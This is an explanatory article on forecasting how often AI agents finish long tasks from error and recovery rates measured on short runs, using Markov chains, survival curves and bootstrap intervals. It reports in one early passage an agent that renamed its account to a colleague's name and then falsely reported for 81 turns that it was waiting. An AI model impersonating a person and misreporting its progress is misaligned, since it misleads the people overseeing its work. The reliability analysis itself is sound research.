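# Predicting an AI agent's success on long tasks from error and recovery rates measured on short ones

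## What is being forecast, and why longer tasks are the test

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. Agents tend to fail more often as their tasks get longer. One way to find out how often an agent will finish a long task is to run it on many long tasks and count. Another is to measure how often it makes and repairs mistakes on short tasks, then use those rates to forecast how often it should finish a task ten or fifty times as long.

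### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to change the date format in a web shop's order export to year-month-day. The agent searches the code, opens a file, edits a function and runs the tests. Each action and the response to it form one *step*, and the whole sequence from request to finish is a *run*.

Suppose the code contains two functions with nearly the same name, and the agent edits the wrong one. This *error* puts the run in an *error state*, which means the agent has made a mistake that later steps can still repair. If the tests fail and the agent reverses the edit and changes the right function, it has made a *recovery*. It may instead continue for a long time and write new code that relies on the wrong edit. A *fatal failure* occurs if the agent does something that makes success impossible whatever it does next, such as overwriting the dates in the live order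 database when nobody has kept a copy.

Real runs can fail in stranger ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

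That agent took 98 actions, which is a poor guide to how much work the task required. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. *Task length* therefore has to mean the work a task requires, regardless of what the agent does. It can be measured in required steps, minutes of human working time, or *stages*, which are parts of a task that each have their own success check and may take many steps.

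### Why forecast at all

Measuring a success rate takes many runs, and long runs are slow and expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time per model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, and that spending at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. That money paid for work rather than tests, but the figures give a rough idea of what it would cost to repeat a run of several days a hundred times.

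Some long tasks are unsafe to run as tests. An engineer can reset a test database, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, a sent message cannot be recalled. They also cite frameworks in which an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can issue the same payment again. A bank cannot let an agent fail on real customers to find out how often it would get through a month of refunds. It can build a simulated bank, but the simulation has to reproduce whatever makes agents fail in the real one.

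Test suites also have few long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the usual measure, the *time horizon*, which is how long humans take on tasks that an agent completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. It indicates how demanding the tasks are, and the agent may finish them in far less time.

When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite. The update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and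 colleagues, 2026).

A tester also cannot make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### The product rule

The simplest forecast assumes that a task has *n* steps, each with the same probability *p* of success. It also assumes that the steps are independent and that failing any one of them fails the task. The probability of completing the task is then *p*ⁿ, a formula called the *product rule*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right should complete about 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Its chance of success falls below half at 69 steps.

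The same idea can be applied to the time a person would need for a task. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. In survival analysis terms, its *hazard* (the probability of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far) is constant. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, and he left open whether it would hold on other kinds of task.

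The product rule ignores recovery. In the web shop, an agent that edits the wrong function and fixes the mistake three steps later has still done the job, but the product rule counts the run as a failure. The rule also assumes that steps are independent, and there is clear evidence against this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports results from runs in which every step is labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If steps were independent, these rates would be equal. Part of the gap may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, since hard tasks contribute most of the wrong steps, including those that follow other wrong steps. This seems unlikely to explain the whole thirteenfold difference, but the figures alone cannot rule that out.

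Dependence between errors can make an error-free run more likely. Suppose the two rates hold throughout a long run, so that errors make up about 4.8% of all steps. If errors were independent at that average rate, 0.7% of runs would go 100 steps without one. Because errors cluster, the share is nearly 5%. However, a run that does go wrong tends to stay wrong for longer than it would if errors were independent. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and it seems best used as a baseline for judging other forecasts.

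### A chain with an error state

A Markov chain is the natural next model. It describes something that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them with certain probabilities at each step. Three states are enough for an agent's run: working correctly, in error, and failed for good. The *transition rates* are the probabilities, per step the agent takes, of making an error (*q*), recovering from it (*r*), and passing from error to fatal failure (*b*). Fatal failure is called an absorbing state because the run cannot leave it.

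Wang and colleagues use invented rates to illustrate how much recovery matters. With *q* at 0.03 and *b* at 0.05, raising *r* from zero to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have avoided fatal failure after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

Engineers used chains of this kind to study the reliability of ordinary software long before language models existed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the method to agents, with a larger set of states that its software derives from records of runs. In its example, a company's refund agent succeeds in 72% of benchmark trials, and the company wants to know how the agent would do if allowed more steps, without running the benchmark again. This question is easy to confuse with the one about longer tasks, but a longer task gives the agent more to get wrong, whereas extra steps on the same task can only help it finish.

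The chain rests on two assumptions. One is that the next state depends only on the present state and not on how the run got there. Under this assumption, an agent that has just edited the wrong function is as likely to recover at its next step as one that has been building on the wrong edit for forty steps. This is literally false of language models, because a transformer (the usual design of such models) conditions each output on everything in its context window, as *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes. The assumption's usefulness therefore depends on how much accuracy the chain loses by ignoring earlier steps.

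A chain with an error state can have a different error rate for each state, so it can account for the jump from 3.0% to 40.4%. It becomes inadequate if the chance of another error also depends on how many errors came before. Experimental evidence suggests that it does. Wang and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who planted wrong earlier answers in a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell. This tendency is called *self-conditioning*.

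The other assumption is that the rates stay constant during the run, so step 400 carries the same risks as step 4. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why longer tasks might fail more often: they offer more opportunities for ordinary errors, they may contain harder individual decisions, and the accumulated history may make later work harder. Only the first is compatible with constant rates. If the hard decisions come late, or if old output in the context interferes with the model's work, *q* rises during the run, and a forecast based on rates from the first twenty steps will be too optimistic.

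Both assumptions can be tested. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the chain with a model in which the next state depends on the last two states, and checks whether runs take as many steps to succeed as the chain predicts. Such tests are worth doing, but tests on short runs can't show whether the assumptions hold over longer ones.

### Why a good fit on short tasks proves little

Two models can agree almost perfectly over the lengths in the data and part company beyond them. Take one agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 on every task. Take another that meets two kinds of task equally often, with a probability per step of 0.999 on one kind and 0.98 on the other. Neither agent ever recovers from a mistake. Arithmetic gives their success rates:

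| Task length (required steps) | Same rate on every task | Two kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 51.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 30.3% |

From 1 to 10 steps, the two agents' success rates differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Telling them apart by overall success rate at 10 steps would take roughly half a million runs. At 500 steps, the second agent succeeds 46 times as often as the first, because nearly all its surviving runs are by then on the easy kind of task. Such differences between tasks or runs that are modeled as alike are called *heterogeneity*, and they are common. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

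A benchmark of real agents shows the same pattern. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent stages, each involving calls to software services, and also on each stage alone. Multiplying the single-stage success rates gives a product-rule forecast for the chain. For two-stage chains, the forecast and the observed success rate were both about 84%, within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. For twenty-stage chains, the forecast was 41.4%, but the agents completed 74.4%. Some of that gap may be due to grading, because a chain could pass without passing every intermediate check used for the single stages. The agreement at two stages was partly luck, because large forecast errors in individual test environments cancelled out.

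A model of this kind therefore has to be tested on *held-out lengths*, which are task lengths beyond all those used in fitting. The *extrapolation ratio* is the length forecast divided by the longest length used in fitting, so going from 10 steps to 500 gives a ratio of 50. Peng and colleagues propose measuring the forecast error with the *horizon residual*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of forecast success to observed success. It is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. For the twenty-stage chains it is about −0.59, so the forecast was too pessimistic. The residual measures the size and direction of the error but does not identify its cause; recovery, easy grading and heterogeneity could each have produced it. Do rates fitted on short tasks forecast success on long ones, and when they do not, what can we learn from the forecast error about the behaviour that the model left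 out?

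## Turning transition rates into a forecast for a longer task

A testable forecast for a long task must give the share of runs that should complete its *n* required steps. The three-state chain gives this share from the rates *q*, *r* and *b* by repeated multiplication. The result depends on what counts as success, and on whether *n* measures the length of the task or the time the agent has to do it.

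### The chain, one step at a time

A run is *clean* if it contains no unrepaired mistake. The table gives the probability of each transition in one step, using rates that Wang and colleagues invented to illustrate the value of recovery.

| State now | Clean next | In error next | Fatal failure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* = 0.97 | *q* = 0.03 | 0 |
| In error | *r* = 0.25 | 1 − *r* − *b* = 0.70 | *b* = 0.05 |
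| Fatal failure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the top row means that no run in the model goes from clean to fatal failure in a single step. A real agent can do this by overwriting the only copy of a live database, but the model has to treat that as an error that turns fatal one step later. The model also gives every error the same 5% chance per step of turning fatal, whether the agent has deleted a database or misspelled a variable. A more careful model would have several error states, but these three states are enough to show how the forecast works.

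If 1,000 runs start clean, 970 are still clean after one step and 30 are in error. After two steps, about 948 are clean, 50 are in error and one or two have failed for good. After three, about 932 are clean, 64 are in error and 4 have failed for good.

There is a shortcut for going further. No run returns from fatal failure, so survival depends only on the four probabilities that connect the two other states. Those four numbers form a 2-by-2 matrix, and moving *n* steps ahead means multiplying by it *n* times. Repeated multiplication by such a matrix splits into two components, or *modes*, each of which shrinks by a constant factor per step. The factors are the matrix's eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is written as 1 − *x*, then *x* must satisfy *x*² − *sx* + *qb* = 0, where *s* = *q* + *r* + *b*. The eigenvalues are therefore

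1 − (*s* ± √(*s*² − 4*qb*)) / 2.

With the rates in the table, *s* is 0.33 and the eigenvalues are about 0.9954 and 0.6746. Survival is certain at the start and still certain after one step, and these two facts fix how much of each mode the survival curve contains:

survival to step *n* ≈ 1.014 × 0.9954ⁿ − 0.014 × 0.6746ⁿ.

The second term starts small and shrinks by a third at every step, so it hardly matters after a dozen steps. From then on, about 0.46% of the surviving runs fail at each step, and the number of survivors halves about every 150 steps. At step 100, survival is about 0.64. The product rule with the same error rate gives 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The estimates differ because an agent with these rates recovers from five of every six errors.

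When errors are rare, the long-run hazard is close to *qb*/*s*, so lowering the error rate and raising the recovery rate both lengthen the half-life. Halving the error rate would lengthen it from 150 steps to about 289. Doubling the recovery rate would help nearly as much, lengthening it to about 266.

### Three meanings of success

Survival is a lenient criterion because it includes runs that are still in error at step 100. The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner's reply would count as surviving, because it had arguably done nothing that made success impossible.

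A stricter criterion requires the run to be free of error at the last step. The same matrix gives a probability of about 0.58 at step 100, which is 0.06 lower than under the looser criterion because that share of runs is still running but in error. The stricter criterion suits a job of fixed duration, such as looking after a server for 100 steps and leaving it in working order.

Most tasks, however, ask for a fixed amount of work. Take a task of *n* required steps, let the agent complete them only while the run is clean, and put no limit on how many steps it takes. Let *g* be the probability that it completes one required step before failing for good. It succeeds at the first attempt with probability 1 − *q*. Otherwise it is in error, from which it recovers before failing with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*), and it then faces the same required step with the same chance *g* as before. So

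*g* = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *r*/(*r* + *b*) × *g*,

which rearranges to

*g* = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *qr*/(*r* + *b*)).

With the rates above, *g* is 0.97/0.975, or about 0.995. Every required step begins from a clean state, so the chances multiply, and the probability of finishing all *n* required steps is *g*ⁿ, or about 0.60 for 100 steps. This is lower than the probability of surviving to step 100 because repairing mistakes takes extra steps, during which the run can still fail. A successful run takes about 111 steps on average to complete 100 required ones.

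| *n* | Not yet fatally failed after *n* steps | Clean at step *n* | All *n* required steps finished, no step limit | Product rule, 0.97ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.8% | 88.1% | 95.0% | 73.7% |
| 100 | 63.9% | 58.0% | 59.8% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 10.1% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 0.00002% |

The ranking of the three criteria by probability changes with task length. Finishing the work is much more likely than being clean at the last step when *n* = 10, but less likely when *n* = 500. A tester who scores short tasks by one criterion and long tasks by another will therefore find a forecast error caused by the change in criterion rather than by the agent.

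Extrapolating directly from short runs without using the chain is also risky. After five steps, 98.9% of runs survive and 91.1% are clean. Raising those shares to the twentieth power, as the product rule would, gives 80% survival and 15% clean at step 100, where the chain gives 64% and 58%. The survival estimate is too high and the clean estimate far too low, even though both start from correct figures, because every run starts clean and the share in error takes about a dozen steps to build up.

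The formula for *g* assumes that recovery returns the agent to where it was before the mistake, with all its finished work intact. If an agent repairs a wrong edit by resetting the whole repository, it loses finished work too, and *g*ⁿ will be too high. The formula also assumes that the agent makes no progress while in error, so that it never mistakes faulty work for finished work.

In the three-state chain, mistakes the agent does not notice belong in *b* rather than *r*, because it never goes back to repair them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyzes a related process in which a model attempts each step until a checker accepts the result or the permitted attempts run out. A run fails if the attempts run out or the checker accepts a wrong result. Extra attempts make running out less likely, but they do not make the accepted results more accurate. If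 1% of accepted results are wrong, at most 37% of runs can complete 100 steps correctly, however many attempts the model has.

### The shape that fixed rates imply

The expression *g*ⁿ is the product rule again, with 0.995 in place of 0.97. Recovery raises the forecast a great deal but doesn't change its form. Each additional 100 required steps multiplies the chance of success by 0.60, just as it would for an agent that never repaired anything but got 99.5% of required steps right. You therefore cannot tell from success rates alone whether an agent recovers from its mistakes, however many task lengths they cover, and need records of individual steps.

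Adding states to the chain, such as separate ones for planning, searching and testing and for several kinds of error, generally adds few new curve shapes. At any moment, the hazard is the average of the states' rates of fatal failure, weighted by the share of surviving runs in each state. In the three-state chain, about 9.2% of surviving runs are in the error state in the long run, and multiplying that share by the state's fatal failure rate of 0.05 gives the hazard of 0.46%. The hazard becomes constant once the mix of states among surviving runs stops changing.

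That mix settles in any finite chain with fixed rates if every non-fatal state can be reached from every other and the chain is not locked into a cycle of fixed length (*Analytic-geometric methods for finite Markov chains with applications to quasi-stationarity*, 2019). Méléard and Villemonais, in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011), credit Darroch and Seneta with the early results for finite chains. They also connect the level hazard to what demographers call a *mortality plateau*. Observations showed the rise in human mortality slowing, or even leveling off, among the very old, whereas demographers had long believed that mortality rises exponentially with age.

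How soon the hazard levels off depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. In the worked example, the hazard is zero at the first step, 0.15% at the second and 0.25% at the third. By step 13 it is within 1% of its final value, and 96% of runs are still alive. Méléard and Villemonais point out that the hazard doesn't always level off before most runs die. If runs die faster than the mix settles, a tester would see only the early, changing part of the curve, because hardly any runs survive to the plateau.

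Reliability engineers have used the same structure to model machines. Volovoi (2017), in *Correcting for Non-Markovian Asymptotic Effects Using Markovian Representation*, considers a machine with two identical parts that runs as long as one of them works. Its states are both parts working, one broken and under repair, and both broken, which correspond to clean, error and fatal failure. When each part breaks and is repaired at the same average rate of once per unit of time, the long-run hazard is 0.586. Averaging over the machine's whole life, including its safer early period, gives 0.5. The gap shrinks as repair gets faster relative to breakdown.

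Volovoi then makes every repair take exactly one unit of time, instead of one unit on average. The Markov assumption now fails, because the chance that a repair finishes in the next moment depends on how long it has been going on. After some early oscillation, the hazard still levels off, but at about 0.625. For agents, this means that a constant hazard on long tasks would be weak evidence for the three-state chain, since other processes also produce one. A chain with the right average recovery time can also put the hazard at the wrong level, in this example by about 6%.

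The condition that every non-fatal state be reachable from every other matters in practice. The earlier agent, with a 0.1% chance of failure per step on easy tasks and a 2% chance on hard ones, is also a finite chain with fixed rates, but no run can cross from a hard task to an easy one. Its hazard starts at 1.05%, falls to 0.34% after 100 steps, and comes close to 0.1% only after several hundred, when almost all the runs on hard tasks have failed. The fixed-rate argument still holds in the very long run, but the "fast" mode decays so slowly that it affects the hazard over the whole range of task lengths a tester might care about.

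One-way transitions between states also delay the plateau. *Quasi-stationary distributions in reducible state spaces* (Champagnat and Villemonais, 2022) shows that the exponential decline in survival in such chains can be multiplied by a factor that grows as a power of time. The three-state chain has this factor if the agent never recovers and *q* equals *b*. With both at 0.03, the hazard is still about a quarter below its final value after 100 steps. With the original recovery rate, it got there in 13 steps.

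The chain predicts that after the first dozen or so steps, the logarithm of the success rate will fall along a nearly straight line as the number of required steps grows. The test can check this prediction, which doesn't follow from using hazards alone, because any survival curve can be written as a product of terms of the form one minus the hazard, as Wang and colleagues do. If the measured line is straight but too high or too low, better estimates of *q*, *r* and *b* might repair the forecast. If the hazard keeps falling over hundreds of steps, as the time-horizon data may or may not show, no values of those three rates can reproduce that decline.

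### A larger step budget is not a longer task

Benchmarks usually limit how many steps an agent may take, and the standard formula for absorbing chains describes success within such a limit. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a chain with two absorbing states, one for success and one for fatal failure. Let *Q* be the matrix of probabilities for moving among the other, unfinished states, and let *w* list the probability of finishing successfully at the next step from each of them. Let *v* give the state in which runs start. The probability of success within *d* steps is then

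*R*(*d*) = *v*(*I* − *Q*ᵈ)*Nw*, with *N* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

After *t* steps, *vQ*ᵗ gives the share of runs in each unfinished state, and multiplying by *w* gives the share that succeed at the next step. Adding these shares for *t* from 0 to *d* − 1 gives the formula for *R*(*d*). The matrix *N* contains the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. As *d* grows, *Q*ᵈ approaches zero and *R*(*d*) rises toward *vNw*, the chance that the agent ever succeeds.

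Here *d* is the budget for doing the same task, not the length of the task. Each term in the sum is a probability and can't be negative, so *R*(*d*) can never fall as *d* rises. If *d* is misread as task length, the forecast will be that success never falls as tasks get longer, when it normally does.

In the worked example, a task of 100 required steps has 200 unfinished states, because each one records how many required steps remain and whether the run is clean or in error. The transition rates are still *q*, *r* and *b*. If the agent is limited to exactly 100 steps, a single mistake makes it fail, so its chance of success is 4.8%, the same as under the product rule. Ten spare steps raise it to 32% and twenty raise it to 52%. With no limit it reaches 60%, which is *g*¹⁰⁰. If the task has 200 required steps instead, the chance of success with no limit falls to 36%.

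Measured budget curves have the same rising shape. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in desktop software, counts a task as completed at a given step budget only if the agent finishes it within that many steps. An agent running the language model Kimi K2.6 completed 17.0% of tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% within 181. It was allowed 300 steps but completed no more tasks after step 200, so the curve had practically reached its ceiling.

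On the hard web-browsing tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200, so its success rate at 100 steps was far below its ceiling. Another 14.5% of runs hit the 200-step limit, so allowing more steps could have raised the success rate to at most 91%. The increase from 44.5% to 76.5% came from allowing more steps on the same tasks, so it does not show that the agent does better on longer tasks.

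Sorting runs by the number of steps they used doesn't solve the problem. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the step limit from 50 to 300 on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web. The typical successful run took about the same number of steps at every limit, while the typical failed run stopped exactly at the limit. In data like these, a group of "long" runs consists largely of failed runs that hit the limit, so its low success rate reflects where the tester set that limit.

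A budget can also distort a comparison between short and long tasks. If the agent in the worked example has 120 steps for every task, it will succeed on almost 95% of tasks with 10 required steps, because it has plenty of time for repairs. On tasks with 100 required steps, it will succeed 52% of the time, against a forecast of 60% from *g*ⁿ. The horizon residual is 0.14, so it would look as though the agent made more mistakes on longer tasks, even though its rates have not changed. The tester can avoid this by forecasting success within the actual budget, or by increasing the budget generously with the work required.

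The confusion is easy to fall into because two papers use the same name for different curves. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) introduced a "reliability decay curve" that shows how often an agent succeeds in every one of several repeated runs, for tasks in four bands of human working time. The longest band covers tasks of two hours or more, so this curve does plot reliability against task length. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies the name to *R*(*d*), which can only rise. *Beyond pass@1* also records human working time separately from the number of tool calls that a correct solution should need, because a pilot study found that the two could differ considerably between kinds of work. Converting a forecast from required steps to human hours therefore requires measuring how the two are related.

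The formula for *R*(*d*) can be used for longer tasks, but only after the chain is rebuilt. In a chain fitted directly to records of runs, *w* depends on the length of the recorded tasks. For example, in one of the chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a run that is calling a tool has a 6.4% chance of completing the task at its next step. That chance would have to be much lower on a task with ten times the work, but increasing *d* does not change it. The worked example instead added states to represent the extra work and held *q*, *r* and *b* fixed. Applying this to real agents requires first measuring those rates, then checking whether they stay the same as the work grows.

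## Estimating the rates from short runs and carrying the uncertainty forward

The transition rates come from counting. A tester labels the state of the run before each step, counts where the run went next, and divides. Take an agent whose true rates are those of the worked example, and suppose a tester records the first 10 steps of 200 runs, all on tasks that need more than 10. On average, rounded to whole numbers, the records would contain these steps:

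| State before the step | Steps | Clean next | In error next | Fatal failure next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,852 | 1,796 | 56 | 0 |
| In error | 127 | 32 | 89 | 6 |

The estimates are *q* = 56/1,852 (3.0%), *r* = 32/127 (25.2%), and *b* = 6/127 (4.7%). With these estimates, predicted survival is 65% after 100 steps and 11% after 500, compared with 64% and 10% under the true rates. The match is this close only because the table contains average counts, and counts from a real sample would scatter around them.

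At the cutoff, 18 of the 200 runs are still in error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the transitions such runs made before the cutoff and does not assign them an ending, which is correct if the rates are constant. Benchmarks usually score a run that stops without solving its task as a failure. A tester who did the same here, counting the 18 as fatal failures, would forecast 0.2% survival at 500 steps instead of 11%.

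### Two ways to get an interval

One method is to give each row of the table a *Dirichlet posterior*, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. In the error row, those probabilities are the chances of recovering, staying in error and failing for good. The tester starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome, called a *pseudo-count*, and adds the real counts. The posterior for *b* alone is a Beta distribution with parameters 7 (six fatal failures plus one) and 123 (the 121 other outcomes plus two). Its middle 95% runs from 2.2% to 9.8%. The same calculation gives 2.3% to 3.9% for *q* and about 18% to 33% for *r*.

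The other method is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws 200 runs at random from the 200 recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recounts the transitions, then does this thousands of times. In the worked data set, the middle 95% of these resamples contain between 2 and 11 fatal failures. If the other counts stayed the same, predicted survival at 500 steps would be 45% with 2 fatal failures and 3% with 11. About one resample in 440 contains no fatal failures, so the survival estimate from it is 100% at any number of steps.

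The Dirichlet calculation treats every step as a separate piece of evidence. If a few unlucky runs contributed most of the error steps, there is less evidence than the step count suggests. Resampling whole runs accounts for this by keeping each run's steps together. For the same reason, if the 200 runs are five attempts at each of 40 tasks, the tester should resample whole tasks.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* computes both kinds of interval for seven agent designs and finds them similar, typically about 0.11 and 0.10 wide for a transition between two unfinished states. However, its validation runs were synthetic, and each set came from a chain with one fixed set of rates. The two intervals should agree under those conditions, but they may not for real runs that differ from each other. Even with the synthetic runs, the estimates for rarely visited states were imprecise. For one design, the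 estimated chance of succeeding on the step after a retry was 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

### From the rates to a long task

To get an interval for the forecast, the tester draws many sets of *q*, *r* and *b* from their posteriors, computes survival for each set and takes the middle 95% of the results. The table compares this interval with the one obtained by varying *b* alone and holding *q* and *r* at their estimates.

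| Steps | Forecast survival | 95% interval, varying *b* only | 95% interval, varying all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 46% to 81% | 41% to 82% |
| 500 | 11% | 2% to 33% | 1% to 37% |

The top of the full interval is twice the bottom at 100 steps and more than 30 times the bottom at 500, although the data are the same. After the first dozen steps, the logarithm of survival is roughly minus the hazard times the number of steps, so any error in the hazard is multiplied by the number of steps. If the estimated hazard is too low by a tenth of a percentage point, the survival estimate is 1.1 times too high at 100 steps and about 1.6 times too high at 500.

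Adding the uncertainty in *q* and *r* widens the interval only a little. The long-run hazard depends mainly on how often the agent makes an error and what share of errors end in fatal failure. The data contain 56 errors, a fair number for estimating the error rate. But only 38 of them have ended in recovery or fatal failure by step 10, and just six of those were fatal. The forecast therefore depends largely on six fatal failures, even though the data cover nearly 2,000 steps.

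Narrowing the interval takes many more runs. To get survival at 500 steps right to within a factor of 1.25 either way, with 95% confidence, the tester would need almost 12,000 ten-step runs, or nearly 120,000 steps. Measuring it directly would take about 600 runs with a limit of 500 steps, or about 125,000 steps in total, since most runs would fail well before the limit. Forecasting never needs a run of more than ten steps, but it starts to save steps overall only when success is rarer. At 1,000 steps, where survival is about 1%, it needs roughly a third as many steps as direct measurement.

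All of these intervals cover only the luck of the sample, not errors in the chain's assumptions.

### Transitions that never appear in the records

The count table has a zero for direct jumps from clean to fatal failure because the three-state chain excludes them, but software that fits chains automatically may allow them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds a pseudo-count of one to every cell so that plausible transitions missing from sparse data don't get a probability of zero. Adding one to every cell here gives the unseen jump a probability of 1 in 1,855, or about 0.05% per step.

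The pseudo-count lowers forecast survival at 500 steps from 11.2% to 8.8%, a cut of more than a fifth, even though it doesn't correspond to any observed event. The size of this cut depends on how the forecast length compares with the number of clean steps in the data. At 5,000 steps, the same pseudo-count would cut forecast survival by more than 90%. With ten times as many runs, the cut at 500 steps would be about 2%.

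Leaving the cell at zero is also an assumption, and often a stronger one. Suppose the agent never meets a certain fatal event, such as the bank locking its account, in 2,000 recorded steps. If the event had a probability of 0.0015 per step, there would still be a 5% chance of not seeing it in those steps. This is an example of the *rule of three*: when something has not happened in *N* trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*N*. At 0.0015 per step, only 47% of runs would get through 500 steps without the event, so the forecast could be about twice as high as it should be, and we could not detect the error from the recorded steps.

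The tester would need about 14,000 steps without the event to keep that possible loss below a tenth. It therefore seems best to rule out only impossible transitions in the model, and to report two forecasts for any other empty cell, one with the rate set to zero and one with it set to the upper limit.

### What ten steps are too few to show

The rule of three assumes that the event is as likely in the recorded steps as in later ones. If the event can happen only after step 100, it will never appear in a ten-step run, however many are recorded. Some failures happen only late in a run, and others begin early but can't be recognized until later.

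The clearest data on how late errors are discovered come from coding agents. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7. Half had become unrecoverable by about step 12, and half had shown visible evidence of failure by about step 16. If a tester stopped these runs at step 10, most would already contain the decisive error, but many would still show no visible evidence of failure.

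If runs were labeled at step 10, some runs in error would then count as clean, which lowers *q*, and some that were already lost would count as repairable, which lowers *b*. Both mistakes make the forecast too optimistic. In the worked data set, if the true number of fatal failures among the 127 error steps were 12 instead of 6, forecast survival at 500 steps would be 2% rather than 11%.

Zhao and colleagues could label the point of no return only in hindsight, as the point after which they saw no successful repair. A tester has the same problem, but can reduce it by letting a sample of the short runs continue to the end and then labeling their first ten steps.

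Slow corruption is even harder to catch, because each step looks reasonable while the agent keeps building on a false belief. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault. The gap between that fault and the visible symptom was typically two-thirds of the run, and in one run it was 126 steps. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the symptom appeared, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model made these annotations, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of them, so the exact shares are uncertain.

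None of the agents' responses in those 95 runs fully removed the faulty belief or plan. This does not show that *r* is zero, because the sample contains only failed runs, and runs in which the agent repaired its error were more likely to succeed and be left out. Estimating *r* requires successful runs as well.

Ten-step runs also rarely fill the model's *context window*, the limit on how much text it can take in at once, so they usually can't show whether a full window causes failures. Whether it does probably varies between tasks. Wang and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Every model tested had runs that broke down, but the breakdowns did not coincide with the window filling up, which is evidence against a full window as the trigger in that benchmark.

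### Recovery rates measured so far

Researchers have begun to count recoveries in real runs. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, had a stronger language model judge the runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks in which agents make calls to software tools. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks, using two language models as annotators and three researchers to check every label. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, whose step labels appeared earlier, also records what happened after each run's first mistake. These works define recovery differently:

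| Source | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Cai | The agent later corrects an erroneous step | 18.7% of erroneous steps |
| Li and Cai | The agent corrects every error in the run | 14.2% of runs with an error |
| Duan and colleagues | The agent resolves an error before the recorded run ends | 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks, 32.8% on web tasks |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | The agent solves the task despite a first mistake | 30.5% of runs with a mistake |

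These figures are closest to the chain's share of errors that eventually end in recovery, *r*/(*r* + *b*), which is 83% in the worked example. They can't be used as *r* itself, which is a probability per step and can only be computed from the total number of steps the agent spent in error, including steps in errors it never repaired. If the error rate stays at 3% and the task has 100 required steps and no step limit, replacing 83% with the 54.8% measured on desktop tasks lowers the chance of success from 60% to 25%. Replacing it with 18.7% lowers the chance to 8%, compared with 4.8% for an agent that never recovers.

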